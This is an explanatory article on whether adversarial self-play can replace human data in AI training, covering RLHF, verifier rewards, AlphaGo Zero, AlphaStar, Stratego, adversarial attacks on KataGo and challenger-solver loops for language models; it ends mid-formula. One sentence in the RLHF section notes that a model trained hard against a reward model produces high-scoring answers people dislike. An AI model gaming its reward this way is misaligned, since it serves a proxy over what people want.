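# Can adversarial self-play replace human demonstrations and feedback in training AI?

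## What do people supply in training, and what would self-play have to replace?

Adversarial self-play trains an AI system by having it compete against itself or attempt tasks that another model designs to be hard for it. The method became known through programs that play Go and chess better than any person. Several research groups have recently applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models have so far depended on people at almost every stage of their training. People wrote the text the models learn from, showed them how to answer requests, and judged which answers were better.

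That dependence is expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of a single human judgement at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten, while a judgement from a language model costs less than a cent. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a second problem, arguing that human tasks may have little left to teach a system that exceeds human ability.

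Suppose a user reports that a function for averaging a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and asks for a fix. The function crashes because it divides by the length of the list, which is zero. The right fix is less obvious, because it depends on the program. The function could return zero, return nothing, or stop with a clear error message. Any method of training a model to handle such requests needs a task, an answer and a verdict on the answer. Self-play would have to replace whichever of these people now supply.

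### Pretraining on human text

A language model begins as a network with random settings. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through it, mostly from the web, and adjust the settings so that it predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

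loss = −log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

The loss is about 0.1 when a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when it gives that token a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

At this stage, nobody sets the repair of the averaging function as a task or judges a repair. But the web contains many programs, bug reports and discussions of division by zero, which people wrote for their own purposes. Researchers call the resulting network a base model, and they use the same name for whatever model a later training run starts from. The network holds a lot of knowledge but has no settled habit of answering. Lambert notes that a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. If it were given the request about the averaging function, it could as easily produce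 a second bug report as a repair.

### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour that a person produces for the model to imitate. Here a programmer would write out a good reply, with the corrected code and perhaps a sentence on what was wrong. Training on such examples, usually called supervised fine-tuning, keeps the loss from pretraining but counts only the tokens of the reply:

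loss = −log P(person's answer | request)

People supply all three parts. A user or contractor provides the request, and the programmer provides the answer. The verdict is implicit because the loss treats the programmer's answer as correct. The classic example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors and fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts.

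A weakness of imitation is that a demonstration gives the model one acceptable answer but no information about what makes another answer worse. If the programmer returned zero for an empty list, the loss penalises code that raises a clear error, even though many users would prefer the error.

Developers have already replaced many human demonstrations with answers written by other models, which is a different method from self-play. According to Lambert, strong models now write better training answers than most people can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Tülu 3, a fully open training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples at this stage, most of them from other models such as GPT-4o. Those models had learned from people, so a training run that uses no human demonstrations can still depend indirectly on a good deal of human teaching.

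### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Nobody can write a formula for the reward when the goal is a quality such as clarity or tone, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates the reward from people's choices.

Suppose the model produces two replies to the request. Reply A makes the function return zero for an empty list, and reply B makes it stop with a helpful message. A person reads both and picks one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a second network, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r such that

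P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If the two replies have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores two points higher, the chance that a person prefers A is about 88 per cent. Fitting minimises −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the recorded choices. Only differences between scores matter, so a high score means that a reply beats the alternatives, but every reply in a comparison may be wrong.

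The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training maximises

average of r(request, answer) − β × KL(model in training ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's current probability and its original one. The setting β determines how heavily drift is penalized. Developers need this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, and a model trained hard enough to maximize its score will produce answers that score well but that people would dislike.

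With a reward model, the user still supplies the task, but the model now supplies the answer, and people judge it indirectly, through a reward model that averages their judgments. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in their training data. Ouyang and colleagues said the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, and they made no claim about "human values" more broadly.

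A language model can also judge answers, including those no program can check, and it costs much less than a contractor. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while model preferences are consistent but biased. Academic studies often find the two comparable, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human preference data has been replaced less than human demonstrations have.

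### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Program repair offers a way around opinion. A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is right, for instance a code executor that runs tests or a proof checker that inspects each step of a proof. For the averaging function, the tests might check that the average of 2 and 4 is 3 and that an empty list gives zero. The objective, which *DéjàQ* (2026) states in this form, is the one from RLHF with the verifier's mark in place of the learned score:

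average of v(request, answer) − β × KL(model in training ‖ starting model), where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise

In each round of training, the model makes several attempts at the same task, the verifier grades each one, and the update raises the probability of the attempts that passed. Some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Lambert notes that a run may return to the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas fine-tuning on demonstrations usually goes through its data once or twice.

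Popular versions of the method compare a model's attempts at the same task with one another. If every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, the model learns almost nothing from the comparison. The value of a task therefore depends on its solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A fixed set of human tasks becomes less useful as the model improves, because it solves more of them on every attempt.

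People wrote the bug report and the tests, although no person writes or reads the repair. A test that requires zero for an empty list has already settled what the function should do. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that coding agents' training tasks usually come with an issue description, a set of tests and the commands to run them, all of which people wrote or curated. The paper adds that this material can be unreliable without extensive human inspection. For the same reason, SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software issues, has a separate subset that people checked by hand.

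In practice, developers combine these methods. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes models as getting form from fine-tuning, taste from preferences and judgement from verifiable rewards. Tülu 3 was trained with the three methods in that order. Later recipes repeat and rearrange the stages, often training several specialist models and combining their skills in a single model.

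### The two forms of self-play

Self-play is training in which the opponent, partner or task-setter is the learning system itself, a copy of it, or a model that learns alongside it. In the symmetric form, the system plays a single game against itself. The standard example is chess, a two-player zero-sum game. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so any improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent. The positions that arise in play are the tasks, the moves are the answers, and the rules determine the result when the game ends.

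The averaging function has no opponent, but asymmetric self-play creates one by dividing the work between a challenger, which sets tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called the two roles Alice and Bob. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes a version for robots. Alice acts until the environment reaches a new state, the environment resets to its starting state, and Bob has to bring about the same result. Bob earns a reward for success, and Alice earns one for goals that Bob cannot reach. Bob can also imitate Alice's path, so the demonstration comes from a machine instead of a person. The designers may add a penalty for undesirable goals, which brings a human preference back in.

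Wei and colleagues apply the asymmetric form to program repair. Their challenger introduces a bug into a working code repository and weakens the tests that would catch it. For example, it could delete the lines that let an averaging function handle empty lists. The solver receives the broken code and, in place of a bug report, the difference between the weakened tests and the originals. A verifier runs the tests on the solver's repair. One language model plays both roles under different instructions, and training updates it on the rewards from both. How to reward a challenger for tasks that are hard but possible is a separate problem.

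The challenger now supplies the task, the solver supplies the answer, and the test run determines whether the answer passes. People still contribute indirectly. They wrote the repository, and the automatic checks on each new bug accept only test files that already existed in it. Programmers' past decisions therefore still define correct behavior, such as whether an empty list should give zero.

### Five things people contribute

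People supply several things at once in a single demonstration, and a method that replaces one of them may not replace the others.

The most basic thing people supply is knowledge, such as what an average is, how a programming language handles division by zero, and which conventions other programmers follow. Models get most of it from pretraining. To illustrate what would happen without such a source, Wei and colleagues imagine a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person might learn every intricacy of the language but would never learn what real codebases contain, because nobody can infer that from the rules of Python.

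A starting skill is the ability to produce a working repair at least some of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already occurs, so if a model never fixes the averaging function, the verifier scores every attempt zero and training has nothing to reinforce. Demonstrations traditionally provide this skill, although a strong base model may manage without them.

People also choose the tasks. Somebody decided that the model should practice on crashes caused by empty lists, and that decision shapes what it becomes good at. Many self-play systems for language models start from a seed set of human examples. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models generate 1,000 queries each without seed examples. The models produced markedly different collections, which the researchers attribute to differences in pretraining. This suggests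 that without a human task list, the human text used in pretraining determines much of what a model practices.

A standard of correctness determines which answers count as right. The rules provide it in chess, and tests usually provide it in programming. Yu and colleagues surveyed the research on self-play for language models and found it concentrated in fields such as code and mathematics, where a program can apply the standard. No such program exists for creative writing or open-ended dialogue.

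Lastly, people say what they want, which is different from saying what is correct. For the averaging function, returning zero and raising an error are both competent repairs, and a verifier can enforce either one. The user's purpose determines which one they need, and a model can't learn that purpose however much it practices repairing code, unless the request, the tests or somebody's feedback contains the information.

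### Three strengths of the replacement claim

Researchers who say that self-play works without human data can mean different things, and evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

| Claim | What people stop supplying | What people may still supply |
|---|---|---|
| No new human labels | Fresh demonstrations and fresh judgements for the run in question | Pretraining text, earlier demonstrations and judgements, tasks, tests |
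| No human tasks or verdicts | All labels in the run, the tasks, and the tests or judgements that settle them | Pretraining text, a base model with a starting skill, rules, prompts, settings |
| No human data at all | Every example of human text or behaviour, including in the base model | The rules of the environment, the learning algorithm, settings |

A developer could fairly easily meet the "no new labels" standard with the averaging function. An already fine-tuned model would practise on old bug reports and their existing tests, and nobody would write or judge anything further. This could save a good deal of money, but it would not show that the earlier human work was unnecessary, because the run depends on that work throughout.

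Training without human tasks or verdicts is a higher standard. Zhao and colleagues try to meet it with a model that writes small programs and inputs for itself, while a Python executor runs each program to establish the right answer. The "zero data" in their title refers to the self-play stage, which uses no outside examples. The models used in that stage, from families such as Qwen and Llama, were already pretrained on human text. The system of Wei and colleagues does not use bug reports or curated test commands, but it does use human-written repositories, and therefore a human standard of correctness. Its base model had also been through supervised fine-tuning.

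To claim that training needs no human data at all, a developer would have to start from a network with random settings. Such a network could not read the request about the averaging function, because the request is in English and the network has not been trained on any human language. Board games avoid this problem. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which extended the self-play method of AlphaGo Zero from Go to chess and shogi, received only the rules of each game as input. People wrote those rules too, but the rules contain no examples of good play or judgements of it.

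## Why does self-play work without human examples in games such as Go?

Go offers the clearest case of a system reaching superhuman strength with no human data. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not learn from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play and overtook every earlier version of AlphaGo.

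### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a board position, the network returns a probability for every possible move, written p, and a forecast of the result, written v, which ranges from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The program uses the network to guide a look-ahead method called Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the most probable move. The search explores 1,600 continuations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.

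Each continuation starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average forecast from the positions explored beyond that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P and shifts towards moves with a high Q. At the end, it converts the visit counts, N, into new move probabilities, π.

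Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search finds that the first two lose stones several turns later, so it explores 320 continuations of the first, 160 of the second and 1,120 of the third. The search probabilities are then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. They usually lead to much stronger play than the network's own probabilities because the search looks at what happens next.

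The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. For each position, z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. The second, summed over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. In the example, this term starts at about 1.83 and can fall to 0.80. The last term keeps the settings small so the network doesn't merely memorise its games.

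The search replaces human demonstrations by giving the network better moves to imitate, and the rules determine who wins. As the network improves, it strengthens the search, which then finds even better moves for the network to imitate. In DeepMind's run, a new version of the network replaced the current best in generating training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match between them. The researchers also added random noise to the search so that it would sometimes try unlikely moves.

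Training can begin from random play because even a random game has a winner. The program learns to predict the winner most easily near the end of a game, and its search carries those predictions back to earlier positions. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 70 hours, it was fighting several battles at once. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It learned to read ladders only late in training, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things people learn.

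### How much would human games have helped?

To compare self-play with learning from human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, identical in design to AlphaGo Zero's, on human games from the KGS Go server. It correctly predicted 60.4 per cent of the human moves in a test set, better than any previously published result, and forecast the results of professional games better than AlphaGo Zero did. Yet AlphaGo Zero beat the network trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training. A network that predicts experts' moves well also predicts their mistakes, which do not help it win.

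After 72 hours of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When the researchers compared network designs on the same set of games, two design changes each added around 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

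AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same network design and learning algorithm. However, its training started from human games, and it relied on some hand-built features. A second AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. This result does not isolate the effect of the human games either, but it makes it hard to argue that AlphaGo Zero needed them.

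Besides the rules, people supplied a scoring method and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the meaning of a position. They also chose the network design and training settings. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), needed no additional knowledge of this kind for its other games. Silver and colleagues had written that the method applies most directly to zero-sum games in which both players see everything.

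### Why zero-sum games need no model of people

AlphaGo Zero's training contains no information about how people play. In a task that requires cooperation, this could be a serious gap, since a system that has only met copies of itself may settle on conventions that nobody else follows. In a two-player zero-sum game the gap is harmless, for a reason that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let u(x, y) be the average payoff to one player who follows strategy x against an opponent who follows y. A strategy may choose among moves at random. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that, in any finite game of this kind,

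max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

The left side is the most the player can guarantee even if the opponent knows the player's strategy and picks the best reply. The right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to. Because the two are equal, the game has a single value, and each player has a strategy that secures it. Such a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

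A player who follows an equilibrium strategy therefore receives at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, even a program built to beat that strategy. If the game treats both players alike, its value is zero, so the player at worst breaks even on average. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all give the same guarantee, so self-play does not have to find the one that people use.

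A strategy with this guarantee is safe, but it may not be the most profitable one. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time. It only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would win every game. A system meant to fully exploit human habits would have to learn what they are.

A strategy's exploitability measures how far it falls short of the guarantee. It is the average amount, beyond the value of the game, that the opponent best able to beat it wins. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. The theorem shows that such a strategy exists, but not that a system will find it by playing against itself.

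### How self-play can go round in circles

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A learner begins by always playing rock, and each new version learns the best answer to the version before it. The second version always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55 per cent test. Yet every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and further training of this kind will not reduce it.

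The cycle disappears from the average if each new version learns the best answer to all earlier versions combined, a method known as fictitious play. The learner again starts with rock, so the second version plays paper. Against an equal mix of rock and paper, paper scores 0.5 per game, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the third version also plays paper. After one rock and three papers, scissors becomes the best answer, scoring 0.5. Repeating this process, with ties settled in the order rock, paper, scissors, gives the following mixtures.

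| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 34.0% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 0.007 |

The mixture approaches playing each move one third of the time, but the newest version still plays a single move, so an opponent who learns that move can beat it every time. To benefit from the method, a developer has to deploy the mixture, for instance by keeping the old versions and picking one at random for each game.

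### Leagues, and the case for human data in StarCraft

Silver and colleagues saw no such oscillation in AlphaGo Zero's training. Cycles are a greater concern in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. Many of its strategies beat one rival strategy and lose to another. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained DeepMind's AlphaStar in a league, a growing population of current learners and frozen copies of past ones (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

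Ordinary fictitious play would waste many games on past versions that the learner already beats. The league instead matched agent A with past opponent B with a probability proportional to

(1 − P(A beats B))^p

where p controls how strongly the matchmaking favours hard opponents. If p is 2 and A wins 90, 50 and 20 per cent of its games against three opponents, it meets them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its matches. The main agents also spent at least 35 per cent of their games on plain self-play. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter could be a poor all-round player and still be useful, because the main agents had to learn to deal with its trick.

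In smaller experiments comparing these ingredients, plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an even mix of self-play and games against hard past opponents. But agents trained by plain self-play became worse at beating some of their past versions. Their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mix. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players.

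The full system also used a great deal of human play. Before any self-play, Vinyals and colleagues trained the agents to imitate human players in 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the agents for departing from the imitation model's choices and rewarded them for following build orders, the sequences in which human players built units and buildings. Another of the smaller experiments measured how much these uses of human data helped.

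| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation model | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from the imitation model | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. The agent trained without human data ended up weaker than that beginner-level opponent. Starting from a model trained to imitate humans was not enough to solve the problem, since reinforcement learning added only 84 points to that model's score. Most of the later improvement came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training.

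Human games help in StarCraft because good strategies are hard to find through exploration alone. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training steers it away from them. To find a good air strategy by chance, it would have to choose suitable actions over thousands of steps, with roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step. The agent can learn from human games that such strategies exist. The minimax theorem guarantees that a safe strategy exists in StarCraft too, but it doesn't show how to find one.

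The experiment shows that imitation can make a very large difference with a realistic amount of computing, even in a two-player zero-sum game. It used only one map, one match-up and limited training, so it cannot show that self-play would fail with unlimited computing.

### Stratego without human games

The board game Stratego is strong evidence that self-play can work without human examples even when a game involves hidden information and circular strategies, although AlphaStar might suggest otherwise. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and tries to capture the opponent's flag without knowing which piece is which. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. Players must also be unpredictable, because a bluff works only if the opponent cannot tell it from a real threat.

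Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built a Stratego program called Ataraxos that learned entirely from its own games (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). To prevent cycling, they controlled how fast its strategy could change and penalised it for straying far from random play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner facing mostly rock would shift only slightly towards paper, while the penalty would pull it back towards playing each move a third of the time. Its play would then spiral in towards the equilibrium without any need to average over old versions.

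A permanently strong penalty would leave the program playing too randomly, so the researchers reduced it during training while also making the updates smaller. If they reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety, it stopped learning and it often became easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also has a belief network, which estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play provides the correct answers for training this network, because the program has access to both sides' pieces. During a match, the belief network generates plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, and a search plays out candidate moves in each one. The search has to stay close to the strategy learned in training. Without that restriction, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it achieved with no search, because the search had overfitted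 to quirks of the program's own play.

After 163 million self-play games, Ataraxos played four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer over three weeks, winning 15 games, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Top players noticed that it placed its flag in back corners more often than people do, although they consider a flag there difficult to defend. It also used some bluffs they regard as far too risky. A program trained to imitate these players would have been less likely to do either.

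The training cost less than $8,000. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier self-play program for Stratego, used about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that this training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. Better algorithms therefore achieved a stronger result with much less self-play.

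Ataraxos's results against people are impressive, but they do not measure its exploitability. Even a champion can try only a limited number of ideas in 20 games, while a program trained specifically to beat one opponent can try millions. Such programs have found serious weaknesses in Go programs trained by self-play.

### How a weak player can beat a superhuman one

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversary programs to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As the adversary improved, it faced later versions of KataGo and versions that searched more deeply.

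The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary against the modified program. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 95.7 per cent of games even when KataGo explored 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

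The adversary was not a strong Go player. It beat KataGo, which beats human professionals, but amateurs could beat it, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Human experts also learned to carry out the ring attack without help from a computer.

An adversary's win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a stronger adversary may exist. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the game is roughly even, a 72 per cent win rate against KataGo means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.44. On the same scale, a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1. Self-play had made KataGo superhuman against ordinary opponents, but its strategy was still far from the safe one that the minimax theorem describes.

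KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of self-play games from positions that contained such rings. This brought people back into the training, since the developer wrote the first positions by hand and added others that online players had found. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the repaired program and tested two further defences. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining small local patterns, with a transformer.

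| Program under attack | Positions explored per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some version of the ring attack. To a person, the versions differed only slightly and were no harder to stop, but a defence learned against one version failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which the rules prevented it from recapturing. This trick won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move.

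The defences did make attacks harder. A newly trained adversary beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. The adversary that still won 42 per cent at the much deeper setting came from the final round of training.

Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A system that trains only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may have little incentive to explore positions that would expose their shared blind spots. The researchers suggest training with a population of strategies, or with methods like DeepNash's that aim more directly at an equilibrium. They also think training against more attacks might help, because KataGo could learn to resist any fixed attack with fairly little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times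 as much computing as learning to defend against them.

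## How can one model set tasks for another?

A Go program faces harder positions as it improves because its opponent improves too. In asymmetric self-play, the challenger has to create the difficulty deliberately, so it needs its own reward. The simplest rewards don't work, because a challenger that earns points whenever the solver fails can set impossible tasks, and one that earns points whenever the solver succeeds can set trivial ones. Researchers worked on this problem in mazes and simulated physics for several years before applying asymmetric self-play to language models.

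### From Alice and Bob to changing obstacle courses

The 2017 paper that introduced Alice and Bob, *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, based both rewards on time. Alice acts first, and Bob then has to repeat what she did or, in another version, undo it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, then

Bob's reward = −γ t_B

Alice's reward = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

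where γ only sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps that Alice left him.

Suppose γ is 1 and Alice and Bob share 80 steps. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob needs 25 to match her, she earns 15. If he fails, t_B counts as 70 and she earns 60. If she takes 30 steps and he fails, she earns only 20. Alice therefore does best with the shortest tasks that Bob cannot yet complete. When Bob has to repeat her actions, the task is always possible, because she has just done it herself.

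The paper includes a theoretical argument that, in a small, predictable world, Alice and Bob can reach an equilibrium only when Bob knows the fastest route between any two states. If Bob were slower than necessary on some route, Alice could earn more reward by setting that route as a task.

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, each team's strategies set the task for the other, without an explicit challenger. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders scored 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to use ramps to climb in, and within 10 million more the hiders were locking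 the ramps away.

The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the simulator's physics allowed. The hiders responded by locking every box in place before they built. Nobody had rewarded either team for using objects, but each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve.

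The rules of hide-and-seek stayed the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argued that competition on a fixed task could never produce general abilities, so the environment had to change too. Their algorithm paired obstacle courses with simulated two-legged walkers. It altered existing courses into new ones with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and kept those that looked hard but learnable. It also regularly tested walkers on one another's courses. Some of the courses it solved were too hard for walkers that trained on them directly or on a series of steadily harder versions. Walkers sometimes learned the skill they were missing by practicing on a different course.

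### How regret discourages impossible tasks

POET relied on a threshold that people had chosen to decide which courses were too hard. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the threshold with a comparison between two solvers. Their method, PAIRED, trains three systems together. A designer builds mazes, a protagonist learns to solve them, and an antagonist attempts the same mazes. The designer and the antagonist both receive

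regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

and the protagonist receives the negative of this number. To reduce noise, the researchers used the antagonist's best attempt and the protagonist's average.

Suppose a solved maze scores 1 and an unsolved one scores 0. The designer gets no reward if the goal is walled in, because both solvers score 0, or if both solve the maze every time. If the antagonist solves the maze and the protagonist solves it in one attempt out of four, the regret is 0.75. When faster solutions score higher, the designer's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist fails to solve, much as Alice's is. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the regret disappears and the designer has to find a harder one.

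In decision theory, regret is the gap between a result and the best possible result. PAIRED uses its antagonist's result as an estimate of the best possible one, so its designer gets no more reward for a solvable maze that neither solver completes than for an impossible maze.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with two simpler methods. One placed walls at random, and the other, called minimax training, rewarded the designer for lowering the protagonist's score. They tested the agents on mazes none had trained on. In a labyrinth designed by a person, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, agents from minimax training in 10 per cent, and agents trained on random mazes in none. In a second hard maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the other agents succeeded in none.

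PAIRED is also a two-sided zero-sum game, since the designer and antagonist together gain exactly what the protagonist loses, so the minimax theorem applies. If the two sides reach an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist jointly play their best reply, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret across all the mazes the designer could build.

### The loop for language models

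Language models can write their own tasks, so the challenger no longer needs a maze editor. The recent systems differ in detail, but most of them repeat the same five steps:

1. The challenger proposes a batch of tasks, sometimes after seeing examples of its earlier work.
2. A data gate, which is the filter that decides which tasks enter training, removes those that are malformed or otherwise unusable.
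3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times.
4. A verifier marks the attempts, or the solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. The results also determine the challenger's reward.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, making successful attempts and well-rewarded tasks more likely.

These systems usually use the solver's own repeated attempts, rather than a separate antagonist, to check whether a task is useful. If the solver succeeds at least once in eight attempts, the task is possible, and if it also fails several times, it still has something to learn.

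The last step is the reason why difficulty matters so much. Many systems compare the solver's attempts at a task by a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group yields what *F-GRPO* (2026) calls "zero learning signal".

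*DAPO* (2025) describes an open reinforcement learning system that discards tasks with uniform results and keeps sampling until the batch is full. A related approach keeps generating attempts at a task until it has at least one success and one failure. If the chance of success is p, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the average number of attempts this requires as

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

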